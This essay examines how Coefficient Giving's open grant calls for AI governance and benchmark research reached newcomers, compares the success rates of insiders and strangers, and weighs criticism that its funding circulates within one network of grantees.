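| Applicants | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 15% | 3% | 5.4% |
| Grants | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Share of grants | 56% | 44% | 100% |

Four out of five applicants were strangers, so the advertising reached beyond insiders. Most of the grants still went to insiders, and that difference arose when staff chose among the proposals.

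To fund 24 more strangers, the funder could advertise twice as widely and attract another 800 of them, nearly all of whom would write unsuccessful applications. Or it could double strangers' success rate to 6%, perhaps by asking specialists from other professions to help with screening. But if the strangers' plans were that much weaker, raising their success rate would mean funding bad projects. The table doesn't show whether they were, so staff would have to compare the quality of the proposals, ideally with the names removed.

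Strangers' share of the governance call's grants is also harder to interpret because previous grantees could skip the call. If 100 of the 200 people known to staff went straight to their investigators and did just as well there, the call would produce only 15 grants to people staff know, alongside the same 24 to strangers. Strangers' share of the call's grants would rise from 44% to 62%, making the call look more open even though the same people would get money.

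A fair measure would therefore compare newcomers' share of all the funder's governance grants before and after the call opened. If that share rose, the call might have helped. If it stayed the same, the call may only have changed how newcomers reached the funder, since staff could have found some of the 24 newcomers anyway.

### Four ways to broaden a field

Broadening a field can mean funding new recipients, attracting people from other disciplines or countries, generating new ideas, or bringing in newcomers who stay. An open call can achieve one of these and fail at the others.

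New recipients are the easiest to count and to miscount, because the records can list one researcher's grants under several names. Kang's work appears under the University of Illinois Foundation, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Kang personally, so a count of names would include Kang three times. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of 25 grants from around early 2025, includes another $680,000 for Kang's research on AI benchmarks. Altogether, Kang's work received at least four grants, worth $2.36 million.

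The benchmark call made modest progress in bringing in other disciplines and countries. Most of the project leaders whose fields are clear are computer scientists. Cheke, one of the leaders of the Cambridge project, is a psychologist, and the Center for Open Science brought experience in the study of science. Cambridge is the only university outside the United States among the 15 grants, and the official recipient of its grant is an American charity that raises money for it. If the Jena grant came through the call, it would add a second foreign university and a chemist.

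The funder can also widen its range by opening a call on another subject. Arizona State University told its researchers that the 2026 call on global health and AI was not for developing new AI tools. The call might attract economists and health officials who would never have answered the governance call. That would broaden what Coefficient Giving funds, but the number of people working on catastrophic risk might not change.

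New ideas are harder to detect. The benchmark call specified in detail what applicants had to deliver, so it was unlikely to produce many surprises except in their methods. For instance, staff wanted to know whether agents could greatly accelerate research, and Hashimoto proposed a large experiment to test the agents' ideas. Applicants seem not to have taken up some of the call's boldest suggestions. Coefficient Giving had cited a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to ask an AI system to make a million dollars, but none of the 15 notices describes a test like that.

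Before opening a call, a funder could list the 50 projects it most wants to see and keep the list private. Afterwards, it could estimate how many new ideas the call brought in by counting the funded projects that weren't on the list. This wouldn't take long, and it would also show which listed projects the call had failed to produce. Staff would still have to judge whether the unexpected projects were any good.

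It takes years to find out whether newcomers stay in the field. Kang kept receiving grants for related work, but one case is weak evidence, and someone who has continued only with the same funder's money may leave when it stops. Much of a university grant usually supports students and postdoctoral researchers, whose names don't appear in the notices. They may matter more than the professor because they are still choosing what to work on.

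A commenter on defun's *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* suggested a rough standard for judging the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants. The commenter liked the idea of paying two excellent academics to make AI safety more attractive to other academics, but thought the grants, at about $1.5 million, were probably not worth it if they led to only one more person working on AI safety a year later. If they led to ten, the commenter thought they were almost certainly worth it. The grants total $1.59 million, so the most worth paying would be somewhere between $160,000 and $1.6 million per additional person. This ignores the value of the benchmarks, which were the grants' main purpose.

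In the same discussion, defun asked whether the amounts were reasonable, given that Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark. Another commenter agreed that the researchers' salaries alone would usually be much less than the grants. But a funder that doesn't want to manage the work itself may struggle to hire such researchers, and the amounts looked fairly normal for academic grants. Hiring a contractor may be a cheaper way to get one benchmark, but it is less likely to bring a group of students into the field.

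To estimate how many people a call added to the field, a funder could compare the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Suppose it gives 40 narrowly accepted applicants $500,000 each, and three years later 30 of them work on AI governance. If 20 of 40 narrowly rejected applicants do too, the grants added about ten people for $20 million, or $2 million each. A funder that looked only at the accepted applicants would count all 30 as added and put the cost at about $667,000 each.

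Not everyone would agree that the calls should aim to attract newcomers. The commenter who discussed the amounts with defun saw something healthy in naming a neglected activity, paying for the most serious attempts at it and letting "the chips fall where they may". On this view, a useful benchmark from a previous grantee is better than a poor one from a stranger. That seems right for the benchmark call, which was meant to produce measurements, but it is less convincing for a field with too few people to do the work.

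### Does the money stay within one network?

Some critics think the funder's money circulates among people who already know one another. Wang's article in The Stanford Review is a hostile version of this criticism that alleges deliberate coordination. The people behind grantmaking.ai made the milder prediction that large funders would mostly serve repeat grantees and people in their networks.

The grant records offer some support for the milder claim. Open Philanthropy's list from early 2025 gives amounts for 24 grants, totalling $27.9 million. Oxford, Epoch AI, MIT and GovAI received about 60% of that. Two of the grants traced to the governance call are also on the list and account for 4% of the total.

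Spending in 2026 suggests the same. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from that year. It encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for higher salaries. Epoch AI's $68 million renewal is more than double what it had received over the previous four years. The largest grant went to Resolution, a new organisation whose leader, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on alignment for years. Resolution would still be a newcomer in a count of first-time recipients by institution.

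Personal ties are also close. Staff named a set of tasks by METR as an example of an eligible benchmark project. In a footnote to the call, Coefficient Giving disclosed that METR had begun inside an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, the husband of Cotra, who was leading the call. None of the 15 traced grants went to METR. The funder deserves credit for the disclosure, but it also shows how hard it would be to run this call without such connections.

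Coefficient Giving's published statements contain several answers to this criticism, though they don't address Wang directly. Its governance staff expected strong applicants to disagree with them and welcomed people of all political views. In 2026 Coefficient Giving added that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that the field needed many more people from outside its "grantee ecosystem". The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which is meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, is a good example of reaching such people, but staff arranged it themselves, without an open call.

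The routes the funder recommends to outsiders are less reassuring. It points beginners to BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours, job seekers to its grantees, and founders to Project Tailwind. It particularly hopes to attract founders from the leading AI companies. These routes could bring in many people, but most would learn the subject from organisations already in the network or come from companies that its members know well.

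A research group that has done well should usually get repeat funding, because a funder that kept replacing good grantees would waste what it had learned. It would be more worrying if weak grantees kept their funding because staff knew them. Coefficient Giving does end support for some grantees. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $582,000 to FABRIC, a capacity-building grantee, as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. If the funder published how many grantees it added and dropped each year, outsiders could see how closed the network is.
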